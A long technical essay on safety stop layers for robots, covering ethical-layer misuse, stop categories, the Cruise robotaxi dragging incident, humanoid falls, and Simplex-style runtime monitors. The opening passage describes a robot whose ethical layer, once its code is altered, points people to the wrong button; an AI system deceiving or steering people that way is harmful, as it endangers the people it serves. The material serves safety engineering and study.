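- With q = q_h, the robot pointed to the right button whenever the person headed for the wrong one.
- With q = q_e, it went to the winning button itself and ignored the person.
- With q = −q_h, it pointed to the wrong button whenever the person headed for the right one, although it gained nothing by doing so.

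Vanderelst and Winfield consider a technical defence in which a robot must confirm its rules with a secure server before it can work, but they doubt this would deter a determined designer or hacker. They conclude that preventing misuse requires laws.

The experiment shows that the attacker has to change little, but the attacker needs access to the code. Anyone with that access could also rewrite the planner, so how much danger an ethical layer adds depends on what the planner can already do. The layer adds little danger if the planner already predicts people's behaviour well.

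A reversed light curtain would stop the robot when the cell was empty and let it run when someone was inside. This is dangerous, but at that moment the person is no worse off than in a cell without a curtain, because the curtain can only stop or allow the planner's motions.

The argument is stronger against a stop layer that vetoes single commands while the planner keeps offering alternatives. If the planner offers 30 motions and one would hit somebody, a reversed veto blocks the 29 harmless ones and lets the harmful one through. A layer that keeps the robot stopped until a person restarts it can't steer the robot this way. But someone who controls the stop can still do harm by using it, for example while a care robot is lifting a patient out of a bath.

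Vanderelst and Winfield point out that harming people effectively requires knowing their weaknesses, preferences and emotions. A distance check uses only positions and speeds. A layer that also had data on which medicines a patient must not mix would protect her from more dangers, but an attacker could use that data to harm her.

### How much harm to define

Two decades before the e-puck trials, Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, asked four questions about any machine that is supposed to avoid harming people:

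1. How should its designers define harm?
2. How can it avoid harmful actions without needing an impractical amount of computation?
3. What should it do when its goals conflict with avoiding harm?
4. When should it prevent a person from harming herself?

A stop layer that measures distance is simple to specify. Harm means contact with a moving robot, the check takes only a little geometry, the layer's veto always overrides the planner, and the layer never protects people from themselves.

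Weld and Etzioni wanted a wider definition that a computer could still handle, so they proposed a constraint called *dont-disturb*, which names a condition the machine must not upset. A plan satisfies the constraint if every instance of the condition that is true at the start stays true after each action. The machine does not have to repair what was already wrong, so any set of these constraints is consistent. Before adding an action to its plan, the machine checks the action's effects against the constraints. If they conflict, it can change the circumstances so that the harm doesn't arise, or leave the action out.

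The time for each comparison grows only in proportion to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Two alternatives take more computation. A machine that scores every state of the world and looks for the best plan may have to examine all possible plans. Requiring the machine to prove in a rich logic that each action is harmless is also impractical.

For the bleach, the constraint could be that no container may come to hold both bleach and acid. This is easy to check once the layer has identified what is in the bucket. It can read the label, which may be wrong, or use a chemical sensor. If it relies on the planner for this information, it is no longer independent, just as when it relies on the planner for the weight of a load. Weld and Etzioni avoided this difficulty by assuming that the machine has complete and correct information, that every action has predictable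 effects, and that nothing else changes the world, though this last assumption fails when a person is in the room.

Simulation can handle a changing world, but the computation grows quickly. The consequence engine assumed that each stand-in would keep moving in a straight line. Testing 30 actions against ten possible paths for one person would have taken 3,000 seconds of simulated time per cycle, ten times its budget. Adding a second person with ten possible paths would have taken a hundred times the budget. Today's computers are faster, but each additional person still multiplies the work. Thumm and Althoff's shield avoids this by using reachable occupancy, the volume a person's body could occupy. This works because contact depends only on where the bodies are, but there is no comparable volume for the ways someone might misuse a bottle of bleach.

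The fourth question is the most awkward. Weld and Etzioni expected people to find a machine that protected them from themselves extremely annoying. Without information about their goals, it might work against them. For example, a robot that blocked everyone walking towards an open machine would also block the mechanic coming to repair it. The robot might also neglect useful work to look for dangers to prevent.

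### A narrow layer or a broad one

Engineers can check a narrow layer, which is also the reason for having a separate stop layer at all. A broad layer is much harder to check because it has to recognise objects and infer intentions, probably with learned models like the planner's. If it can also replace the planner's actions, a mistaken attempt to prevent harm can drive the robot into someone.

However, Winfield (2014) argues in *Robots with Internal Models* that safe autonomous robots may be impossible without such simulations. Vanderelst and Winfield give a reason in their preprint: with a simulator, designers don't have to list every hazard in advance, because the robot works out the hazards as it goes. The experiments only partly support this. The e-puck's engine could work out that a particular path led into the hole, but its programmers had entered the hole's location, and the engine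 could not respond to changes in its surroundings.

The objection is much stronger for a household humanoid than for a welding arm. In a kitchen with hot pans, knives and cleaning products, a layer that prevents only harmful contact does not address other serious dangers. A buyer who reads that the robot has a certified safety system may assume it covers those too.

A designer can combine the narrow stop layer with a broader checker that can refuse a task before it starts but can't cancel a stop or order a movement. The narrow layer keeps the final authority to stop the robot. A mistake by the checker therefore can't weaken the protection against contact, just as a mistake by a learned detector can't if the detector can only add stops to a scanner's. The checker can also take longer than the stop layer, because a robot can wait a second before it begins to pour, whereas an arm moving at one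 metre per second would travel a metre in that time. Vanderelst and Winfield's design already allows for checks on whole tasks as well as on single movements.

This arrangement still wouldn't rescue anyone. A cover on the open shaft would protect the person walking towards it better than either layer.

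## What the robot does when it is stopped

The separation formula and the shields both treat a stopped robot as harmless. That is mostly true of an arm bolted to the floor, with an empty gripper and nobody touching it. In other cases, the outcome depends on how the robot stops and in what position.

### Three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts their power. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt, but leaves them powered.

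| | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Brakes clamp; the arm may leave its path | Stays on its path, then the brakes clamp | Stays on its path; the motors hold it |
| Held load | Hard jolt; falls if the grip needs the same power | Gentler; may fall once the power goes | Gentler; the grip keeps its power |
| Time to stop | Short with strong brakes, long without | Depends on the programmed braking | Depends on the programmed braking |
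| Main weakness | Nothing steers the arm while it slows | Needs a working controller while braking | The motors could start again |

Most industrial arms have spring-loaded brakes that electric current holds open, so the brakes clamp when power is lost. Each joint then brakes as fast as it can, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that the arm can leave its programmed path. A machine without strong brakes coasts. If friction slows it at 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs two seconds and one metre to stop from one metre per second. The arm in the worked example for the separation formula needed 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres, with its motors braking. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of a motor drive manual, tells users to keep people out of the area until an axis has finished coasting.

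Category 1 avoids most of this, but its controlled braking can fail. According to ABB's manual for one of its robot controllers, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the motors brake the arm for about one second before the controller cuts their power. Schneider Electric notes that the controlled braking on its drives is not safety-relevant. If the braking fails and nothing monitors it, an arm moving at one metre per second can travel another metre before the controller cuts the power. An engineer who relies on a 15-centimetre braking distance therefore needs a separate monitor that cuts the power early if the arm isn't slowing as it should.

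Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety system has a fault. A controlled stop might fail in these cases, because the faulty part might be the one controlling the stop. Category 2 suits cells that people often walk through, since the arm can resume immediately. It also needs a monitor that cuts the power if the arm moves when it should be still.

Braking also pulls on whatever the gripper is holding. A five-kilogram box that slows from one metre per second to rest in 0.3 seconds pulls with about 17 newtons. If mechanical brakes stop the arm in 0.1 seconds, the pull is 50 newtons, about as much as the box weighs. An electromagnet drops its load as soon as it loses power. Suction cups hold until the vacuum leaks away, so the load can fall on someone a minute after the arm has stopped safely. Designers can avoid this by using springs to keep the gripper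 closed.

### The pinned person

An arm that stops while it is pressing someone's hand against a table keeps pressing. In the example used earlier for energy limits, the hand behaved like a spring with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, and the force peaked at 271 newtons, when the arm had squeezed the hand by 3.6 millimetres. If the brakes lock there, the force stays on the hand until somebody moves the arm. A category 2 stop is no better, because the motors hold the arm in position and resist if the person tries to push it away.

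An arm that has stopped with someone's hand trapped is not in a safe state, because it can't stay where it is without hurting them. It could back off a few centimetres along the path it just travelled, which was clear a moment ago, but another person may have stepped into that space. If the hand is caught in the arm's elbow, a movement that opens one gap may also close another.

A second remedy is to have the motors carry only the arm's own weight, so that the trapped person can push it away. This works without locating the person, but it requires power and an accurate figure for the load, because an arm that compensates for the wrong weight will sink or rise. Rescuers can also release the brakes of many arms by hand, but gravity may then bring the arm down on the trapped person.

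### A car that stopped and then drove on

A machine that moves again after a collision needs correct information about what it hit. A driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lacked that information after a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and put her in the Cruise car's path, according to Luu's summary of the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report for the two companies. The engineering firm Exponent found that the Cruise car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it struck her. She fell, with most of her body out of view of the car's laser sensor, and the left wheel ran over her before the car stopped (Carrier Management, 2024).

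The car could have stayed there, but its software classified the frontal impact as a side collision, and the car began to pull over to the kerb. It drove about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath.

Pulling over generally makes sense, because a car stopped in a traffic lane isn't safe either. But this manoeuvre was safe only if the software was right about the collision, and it was wrong about both the collision and the car's location. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, and that a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her.

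Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her, according to documents reviewed by Bloomberg News (Fortune, 2024). California suspended the company's driverless licence on 24 October.

A more cautious rule would keep the car where it is after any contact with a person until someone has checked underneath or its sensors positively confirm that the space is clear. More cars would block traffic after minor collisions, but that is much less serious than dragging someone. The rule doesn't work for the pinned hand, where staying still causes the injury. Designers have to choose the behaviour after a stop for each machine, and prefer one that does little damage even if the machine's assessment of the situation is wrong.

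### What happens when a walking robot loses power

A two-legged robot constantly adjusts its joints to stay upright, so a category 0 stop makes it fall. "It can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint. Manufacturers told the newspaper they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. But humanoids are getting heavier, and most have so far worked away from people.

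Agility Robotics' new Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 1,100 joules. That is roughly 700 times SARA shield's limit for a blunt blow to the chest, although a person hit by the robot would absorb only part of the energy.

A falling robot also needs a lot of clear floor around it. If it topples like a rigid pole from a lean of five degrees, it takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the ground, and a person walking towards it covers 2.1 metres in that time. Digit 5 can reach 2.2 metres high, so with its arms raised it could hit someone that far from its feet. Adding the two distances gives a protective separation distance of about 4.3 metres, before any allowance for reaction time or sensor error. A real robot's knees would probably buckle and bring it down closer to its feet, but an engineer can't count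 on that without testing it.

### How Digit's stop changed

By the third generation of Digit, the robot's only functional safety was a remote emergency stop, according to Agility Robotics' published history of its safety equipment. The company then added an external safety controller. When communication with that controller failed, the robot fell.

Stopping a factory arm when a signal disappears is good practice. The safety circuit can't distinguish a broken wire from a request to stop, so it stops the arm in both cases, which loses some production. But on Digit, the same practice made the robot fall when a communication fault occurred.

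Agility next added an onboard safety PLC, which can intervene if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before the power is cut or when communication fails. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the PLC provides safety functions at PL d, but not whether that rating covers the software that keeps Digit upright while it stops. A rating for "stop without falling" would have to cover that software, because a safety function includes the machine's final reaction.

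Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, and it kept the robots behind barriers. At the Automate trade show in 2025, its chief product officer, Melonee Wise, said there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids, as Tech Briefs (2025) reported. By "cooperatively safe" she meant that a robot and a person can share a space without handling the same object. Wise also explained that the methods used for driverless warehouse carts, which stay safe by never touching anything, are not enough for humanoids because they need to touch things to be useful.

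### Digit 5

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. It monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the announcement quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). In the promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, told Ars Technica that the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. According to techAU, a separate safety controller triggers the response.

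Sitting down is a sensible choice for a robot that can't simply switch off. A seated robot has a low centre of mass and a broad base, so it would fall a much shorter distance if it then lost power. But sitting down takes time because the robot has to keep its balance. If it needed two seconds, a person walking towards it would cover 3.2 metres before it was seated. A robot holding a 22.7-kilogram load, the most Digit 5 can lift repeatedly, also has to keep hold of it or put it down safely.

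In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, published before the unveiling, Agility called cooperative safety a hard problem and said, "we have solved it." Outside bodies have confirmed much less. An earlier Digit passed a field evaluation by a test laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* acknowledges that such evaluations are site-specific, so a pass at one warehouse doesn't certify the robot at another, let alone a new model without barriers. TÜV Rheinland is still inspecting Digit 5's safety computer, NVIDIA's IGX Thor, for certification readiness, according to NVIDIA.

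| Digit 5 | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Avoiding, stopping or sitting near people | Described by Agility and shown in its video |
| CE mark, for sale in the EU | Expected |
| Early access for customers | Expected in the first half of 2027 |
| General availability | Expected by the end of 2027 |

The date for general availability has changed. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* reports that in late 2025 the company was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027.

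Agility has since added equipment from FORT Robotics, a maker of safety controls. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot, and systems that alert the robot to people its own sensors can't detect. The pendant has the same limitation as any emergency-stop button. The external sensors could be more valuable, because a camera on a wall can cover the far side of a corner.

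### Stopping needs the software that the layer overrules

The stop layer on a walking robot can't stop the legs safely without the software that keeps the robot balanced. That software also carries out the planner's commands, even though a stop layer is supposed to work whatever the planner does.

How serious this is depends on whether the manufacturer has separated balancing from choosing tasks. The humanoid in the Siemens cell has separate walking software, so the layer can ignore the program that chooses which cube to pick up and still use the program that keeps the robot balanced. Many newer humanoids use a single learned policy to move and balance the whole body, so the layer has no separate balance program to use.

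Even a perfect balance controller can't always stop the robot on the spot. In the simplest model of walking, the body is a point mass at a constant height z on weightless legs. When the mass is a horizontal distance x from the supporting foot, it accelerates away from the foot at (g/z)x, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A body moving forward at speed v comes to rest exactly above its foot only if the foot is this far ahead of it:

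x = v√(z/g)

If a walking robot's body is 0.9 metres up and moving at one metre per second, its foot has to land 0.30 metres ahead of the body for it to stop. If the stop signal arrives just after the foot has landed closer than that, the robot has to take another step, possibly towards the person it is stopping for. The stop layer has to include those steps in the stopping distance and check that the floor there is free.

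If the balance controller is faulty, the stop layer can only cut the power or hand over to a backup. A backup controller that only stops the robot and sits it down would be simpler to test than one that also carries totes. But it would have to take over mid-movement, from whatever posture the faulty controller had left the robot in. The shield for robot arms avoids this problem by blocking any step from which its stored braking motion would no longer work. A humanoid would need the same check for its balance, which is much harder to compute for a body that can tip over.

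### A reflex that works alongside the balance policy

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexArc*, give a humanoid a fast reaction to touch without switching off the policy that balances it. Their robot is a Unitree G1, the model used in the Siemens cell, in a suit with pressure-sensing patches on its wrists, elbows, knees, chest, back and feet. The balance policy updates 50 times a second, so a touch signal can wait up to 20 milliseconds before the policy reacts. The reflex takes a shorter route:

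1. Each patch has 128 sensing points and reports 300 times a second. Software looks for a compact group of neighbouring points whose readings rise together, because vibration from walking is more spread out. It locates the contact within 5 milliseconds.
2. A solver computes a new posture for all 29 joints in under 4 milliseconds. The posture moves the touched part away from the contact while limiting sideways movement of the robot's centre of mass.
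3. The command reaches the motors within 10 milliseconds of contact, without passing through the policy.

The balance policy would normally undo this. Its training taught it to correct any departure from the planned posture, and a sudden withdrawal looks like an error. The team therefore hides the reflex from the policy. If the reflex changes the joint angles by Δq, the software subtracts Δq from the measured angles s before the policy π receives them, then adds it to the policy's output:

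command = π(s − Δq) + Δq

Suppose the reflex bends the elbow by 20 degrees. The policy receives an angle 20 degrees smaller than the real one, so it doesn't try to undo the bend, and the software adds the 20 degrees back before the command reaches the motor. Because the withdrawal still changes how the body moves, the team also penalised the policy during training for departing from what it would have done without the reflex, and had it practise recovering from thousands of simulated collisions. After the withdrawal, the policy can walk the robot away from the obstacle.

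To measure the benefit of a faster reflex, the team had the robot swing its arm down onto a box with a force sensor, with and without a 20-millisecond delay in the reflex. Without the delay, the first force peak was 34% lower (14.25 newtons instead of 21.64), and the impulse, which is force added up over time, was 0.123 newton-seconds instead of 0.263. This is good evidence that 20 milliseconds matter in a light impact, but the forces were far below those of a 129-kilogram machine falling over.

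The team also removed parts of the design one at a time.

| Version | Survival | Average withdrawal held | Trials that hit the same obstacle again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 99.2% | 11.1 cm | 59.4% |
| Policy not trained with reflexes | 82.0% | 5.7 cm | 90.9% |
| Reflex not hidden from the policy | 99.2% | 6.7 cm | 58.3% |
| No training to walk away afterwards | 77.3% | 7.0 cm | 88.0% |

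When the team didn't hide the reflex, the robot survived just as often, but the policy cancelled much of the withdrawal. If "survival" means staying upright, even the complete system fell in about one trial in 125. That rate is respectable for a research robot but far too high for a safety function used beside people. The complete system also hit the same obstacle again in most trials.

ReflexArc isn't a full stop layer, because it reacts only after contact, doesn't distinguish a person from a shelf, and gives no protection where the suit has no patches. It also depends on a policy trained to work with it. In a test with a general-purpose motion policy that wasn't retrained, the withdrawal was added to the motion the policy was meant to follow, and the robot still withdrew, but markedly more slowly. The method could be most useful against pinning, since a robot that pulls back within 10 milliseconds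 has less time to trap anyone.

### Designing for the fall, or removing the legs

Some designers accept that the robot will sometimes fall and try to control how it falls. SafeFall, a research system that Wang and colleagues cite, hands control to a protective policy once a fall is unavoidable. Neura Robotics, a German manufacturer, takes a related approach with 4NE1, a two-legged robot weighing 176 pounds (80 kilograms). Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, for example, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building.

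Collapsing inwards makes the danger zone smaller. A rigid 1.8-metre robot that can topple in any direction could hit someone anywhere in an area of about 10 square metres. If it always landed within half a metre of its feet, that area would be less than 1 square metre. But someone standing beside it would still be in danger, and a motion that protects the robot's hardware could still injure a person underneath. If the joints need power to fold in the right order, the design would not work in a complete power failure. Reger's description is a company claim made without test results.

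A robot could use ReflexArc's reflex to pull away from a light contact while it still has its balance, and a controlled collapse once it has lost its balance. The switch between them would need careful testing, because collapsing too early makes the robot fall when it could have stayed up.

Wheels avoid most of the problem, because a wheeled robot at rest does not need a controller to stay upright. Dexmate, a California company, puts the battery and electronics of its robot in a wheeled base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the newspaper, "It will not fall." A wheeled robot can still tip forward, however, if it brakes harder than gb/h, where h is the height of its centre of mass and b is the horizontal distance from there to the front wheels. With b at 0.3 metres and h at 0.5, the limit is 5.9 metres per second squared. If a heavy load on raised arms lifts the centre of mass to one metre,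 the limit falls to 2.9, which is less than the braking in the worked example for the separation formula. The stop layer can allow for this by braking more gently when the arms are up.

*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report on Digit 5 printed in Claims Journal, also describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled ones. Legs are worth that risk only where a robot has to step over things or climb.

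### The standard that is still missing

ISO 25785-1 will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, meaning robots that would fall over if their controllers stopped working, including two-legged humanoids. It is a type C standard, which covers one kind of machine in detail. It does not cover homes or shops, so a household humanoid would need other rules. A North American group is preparing a related technical report, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108.

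The ISO expert panel expects to publish the standard by mid-2028, according to the Wall Street Journal. If both schedules hold, Digit 5 will go on general sale about half a year earlier, and Agility will have to base its safety case on standards written for other machines. The company is also helping to write the new standard. Tech Briefs lists Kevin Reese of Agility as project leader in the US delegation, alongside Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics and Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group. Agility and Boston Dynamics have more experience of falling robots than anyone else, but they also have a commercial interest in what the standard requires.

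The panel may have the most trouble specifying the evidence for a controlled stop. If the standard treats stopping without falling as a graded safety function, manufacturers will need a failure rate for the software that keeps the robot upright. Ding and colleagues had no such figure for the Siemens cell.

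## Keeping the stop layer independent of the planner

The software that lets a humanoid stop without falling also carries out its planner's commands, so one fault in that software can both cause a dangerous movement and prevent the stop. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables two supposedly separate systems at once. An arm bolted to the floor can have the same problem if its planner and stop layer use the same camera, because grease on the lens can keep both from detecting a worker.

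A single fault shared by the planner and the stop layer can cancel most of what the stop layer adds. In an invented example, a planner issues a dangerous command once in 100 hours, and the stop layer fails to block one in 10,000 of those commands. If those failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in a million hours. Adding a shared fault that affects both systems once in 50,000 hours would let dangerous commands through 21 times as often. Making the stop layer ten times more reliable would then reduce that rate by only 4%.

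### Five things to keep separate

| Kind of independence | What it requires | A fault that sharing lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The layer measures people and the robot with its own sensors | Grease on the only lens hides a worker from both systems |
| Computing | The layer has its own processor, memory and software | The planner's program fills the memory and the stop program freezes |
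| Power | The layer has its own supply | A brief voltage dip makes both computers miscalculate at the same moment |
| Path to the motors | The stop signal reaches the drives without passing through the planner or its network | The planner floods the network and the stop signal arrives late |
| Information | The layer does not rely on what the planner reports | The planner labels a crouching worker as a pallet and the layer accepts the label |

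A complete loss of power is usually less dangerous than a dip, at least for a robot arm, because the drives stop when the run signal from the stop layer disappears. During a dip, the layer may keep running but miscalculate, and it may continue to send the signal when it should stop the arm.

Shared sensing has caused trouble in aviation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Understanding and Managing Complexity Risk* describes a Boeing 777 whose flight computers acted on false speed and acceleration data from one faulty source. More computers would not have helped if they had used the same data.

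Separate hardware gives no protection against a shared design error, because two copies of a program on two computers make the same mistake at the same time. Such errors are the main concern about common-cause failure in nuclear plants' digital control systems, according to *GURU* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI agents in engineering. The established defence is to use different designs. Canadian regulators require a nuclear plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems and as isolated as possible from one another, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

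Robots rarely get that much separation, because every extra sensor, computer and battery adds weight and cost. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that a diagram with two separate boxes does not in itself establish independence, and that the safety case has to examine shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory.

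### The Simplex argument

An independent stop layer can't prevent harm if it takes over too late. In a 2001 paper, the computer scientist Lui Sha worked out when a simple, verified controller can guard a complex one that nobody can verify, an arrangement he called the Simplex architecture.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts a list correctly but can't prove it for a much faster one. They run the fast program inside a verified component that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The component then checks in one pass through the list that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, however bad the fast program is, and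 Sha notes that even a person could replace the fast program.

A robot's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether a movement is the right one. Sha therefore asks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. The complex controller may carry out even a foolish command if it passes this test, but the simple controller takes over if recovery is in doubt.

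The takeover has to come well before the danger point. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car approaching a wall. The car obeys the rule "don't touch the wall" until the moment of impact, but long before that it may be going too fast to stop. At speed v and distance d, with a maximum deceleration a, it can stop only if

v² ≤ 2ad

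The arm from the worked example for the separation formula brakes at 3.3 metres per second squared. It can avoid a motionless hand 10 centimetres away only if it is moving at 0.82 metres per second or slower. At 1.0 metre per second, no controller can prevent contact from that distance. The arm shield described earlier applies the same principle.

### Why the fallback should be simple

An obvious alternative is to write the complex program three times and let the majority decide. The 2001 paper argues against this with a small model, which Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises in a set of slides. A program's reliability is

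R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on developing it, t is the running time and k is a constant. Since budgets are finite, three teams get a third of the effort each. The table applies the model to a complex program that has a 10% chance of failing over some period when it gets the whole budget.

| Use of the same budget | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 10% |
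| Three complex programs with a majority vote | 18% |
| Two complex programs, with a perfect check that rejects wrong results | 3.6% |
| One complex program and one a tenth as complex, with the same check | 0.4% |

The model assumes that the programs fail independently, which Sha concedes is hard to achieve in practice. It also assumes a perfect check, which for a stop layer includes detecting the person. If the check misses one in ten of the complex program's failures, the chance of failure in the last row rises from 0.4% to 2.3%, and most of the remaining risk comes from those misses.

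The fallback can be simple because it doesn't have to do the complex controller's job. For example, a braking routine can guard a laundry-folding planner without being able to fold laundry. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry between the fallback and the complex controller fundamental to Simplex.

Sha illustrates the principle with the Boeing 777's flight control system. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

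### Where the premises can fail

Sha names three properties that engineers have to verify before they can rely on such a design: protection, timeliness and fault tolerance.

Protection means that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component. That protection fails if the planner can overwrite the stop layer's memory, or if an update to the planner also replaces a file that the stop layer uses.

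Timeliness means the simple component runs when it is due. A correct stop program can still finish late if the planner is occupying the memory bus they share. An arm moving towards a person at one metre per second gets five centimetres closer during a 50-millisecond delay.

Fault tolerance means that the simple component works despite every fault its engineers have allowed for, but they may have left some out. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on driving that Sha co-authored, assumes that the brakes and all the sensors work and that obstacles stand still, though its guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away. A worker stepping towards a robot is doing neither, so a robot's stop layer needs the allowances for human movement that the separation formula and the shields make.

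The switching rule also depends on a model of the machine, which a wet floor or a heavy load can make inaccurate. Hobbs and colleagues add that the longer a recovery manoeuvre takes, the more sensitive its forecast is to noise. This is a particular problem for humanoids, which can tip over. A humanoid that takes two seconds to sit down needs a much longer forecast than an arm that stops in 0.3 seconds.

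### Runtime assurance in aviation

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor called over the radio for him to recover. A system called Auto GCAS calculated that the aircraft was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

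Hobbs and colleagues use this incident to introduce runtime assurance, a family of methods that includes Simplex. A monitor checks the machine's state and its main controller's commands, and a backup replaces or modifies a command when necessary. The main controller can be a neural network or, as in the F-16, a human.

Because the monitor makes no assumptions about the main controller, engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification whenever they change that controller. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies this to drones, whose makers could update a complex function without having the whole vehicle certified again. A robot maker that retrains its planner every month would benefit in the same way. Collins Aerospace also asks whether engineers can define suitable monitors. Defining one is fairly easy for an aircraft's position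 on a runway, but the earlier sections suggest it is much harder for a person half hidden behind shelving.

The planner's quality still matters with runtime assurance, which Hobbs and colleagues say is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. Using the invented numbers from the start of this section, a layer that misses one dangerous command in 10,000 lets one through every million hours if the planner issues one every 100 hours, but about once a week if the planner issues one every minute.

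Designers also have to decide when the backup should return control to the main controller. A latched system keeps the backup in control until a stated condition is met, such as an operator reset. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the state is safe again, which saves time but can make the machine switch rapidly between the two controllers. A latched stop is easier to justify near people because a robot that keeps lurching and halting is hard to predict.

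### The Safety Monitor and its second speed sensor

Carnegie Mellon University built an early stop system of this kind for an unmanned ground vehicle with a target weight of 8,500 kilograms and a target speed of 80 kilometres per hour. Wagner, Koopman and colleagues (2009), in *Building Safer UGVs with Run-time Safety Invariants*, describe a small program, the Safety Monitor, that runs separately from the vehicle's controller. It stopped the vehicle under any of four conditions:

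1. The operator commanded an emergency stop.
2. No valid messages were arriving from the operator's console.
3. No valid driving commands were coming from the vehicle's controller.
4. The vehicle exceeded the operator's speed limit.

The path to the brakes was well separated. A dedicated circuit applied mechanical brakes whenever any of its input signals dropped, and the monitor controlled one of those inputs. The vehicle's own software could not override it.

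The monitor's weak point was sensing, because it got the speed from the motion controllers that drove the wheels, which were sealed units from a supplier. If a single fault made these units report 10 kilometres per hour when the vehicle was doing 30, the vehicle's software would speed up to reach its target, and the monitor would detect no violation because it relied on the same false reading.

The team found this by redoing its analysis of possible faults after adding the monitor. It then put magnetic sensors in the wheel hubs and wired them directly to the monitor. The sensors shared no software or data cable with the motion controllers, had largely separate power supplies and were in a different place. A fifth condition stopped the vehicle if the two speed measurements disagreed. The monitor can't identify which measurement is wrong, but stopping is safe in either case.

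The monitor also tested itself. If a test failed, the monitor halted its own program and a separate watchdog circuit triggered the brakes. After a violation, the vehicle could move again only when all conditions were back to normal and an operator had pressed reset.

*Safety for UGVs*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, calls the Safety Monitor "completely independent" of the vehicle's other systems. That is slightly too strong, because the monitor and those systems partly shared power and took the speed limit from the same console. The institute adds that the rules can vary with how close people are, but none of the five listed conditions involves detecting anyone. The monitor is therefore a better model for separating a stop layer than for predicting harm.

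### Two computers that have to agree

Detecting people in three dimensions takes more computing power than most certified safety processors have. *System Architecture for Safety Applications* (Denenberg, Vu and colleagues, 2023), a patent held by Veo Robotics, describes a system that runs the heavy calculations on two ordinary server-class computers and uses a small certified safety processor to check whether the results can be trusted.

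In the version for robots, up to eight depth cameras watch the cell. Each cycle works as follows:

1. The safety processor generates a random 32-bit number, records the time and sends the number to the cameras, which take a new image.
2. The number travels with the image data to both computers. Each one builds a three-dimensional map of the cell, predicts where the robot could go and calculates the protective separation distance.
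3. Both computers return their decision, some intermediate results and the number.
4. The safety processor stops the robot if either answer is late, if a number is wrong or if the results disagree. Otherwise it forwards the decision to the robot's controller.

The random number lets the processor measure how old the data is. Without it, a computer that had frozen on an image of an empty cell could keep reporting that nobody was there. Intermediate results are useful because the final decision may be only a yes or no. Two computers can both output yes even when one has processed the data incorrectly, and comparing their maps makes such a fault easier to find.

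This design catches random faults in one of the two computers but can miss faults they share. For example, if the same wrong camera calibration makes both place a worker half a metre too far away, the comparison finds nothing wrong. The patent allows the computers to have different processors and operating systems, divide the space along slightly shifted grids or each process a different sensor channel. But if their calculations differ, the processor that compares their results can compare only the decisions, so it detects fewer hardware faults.

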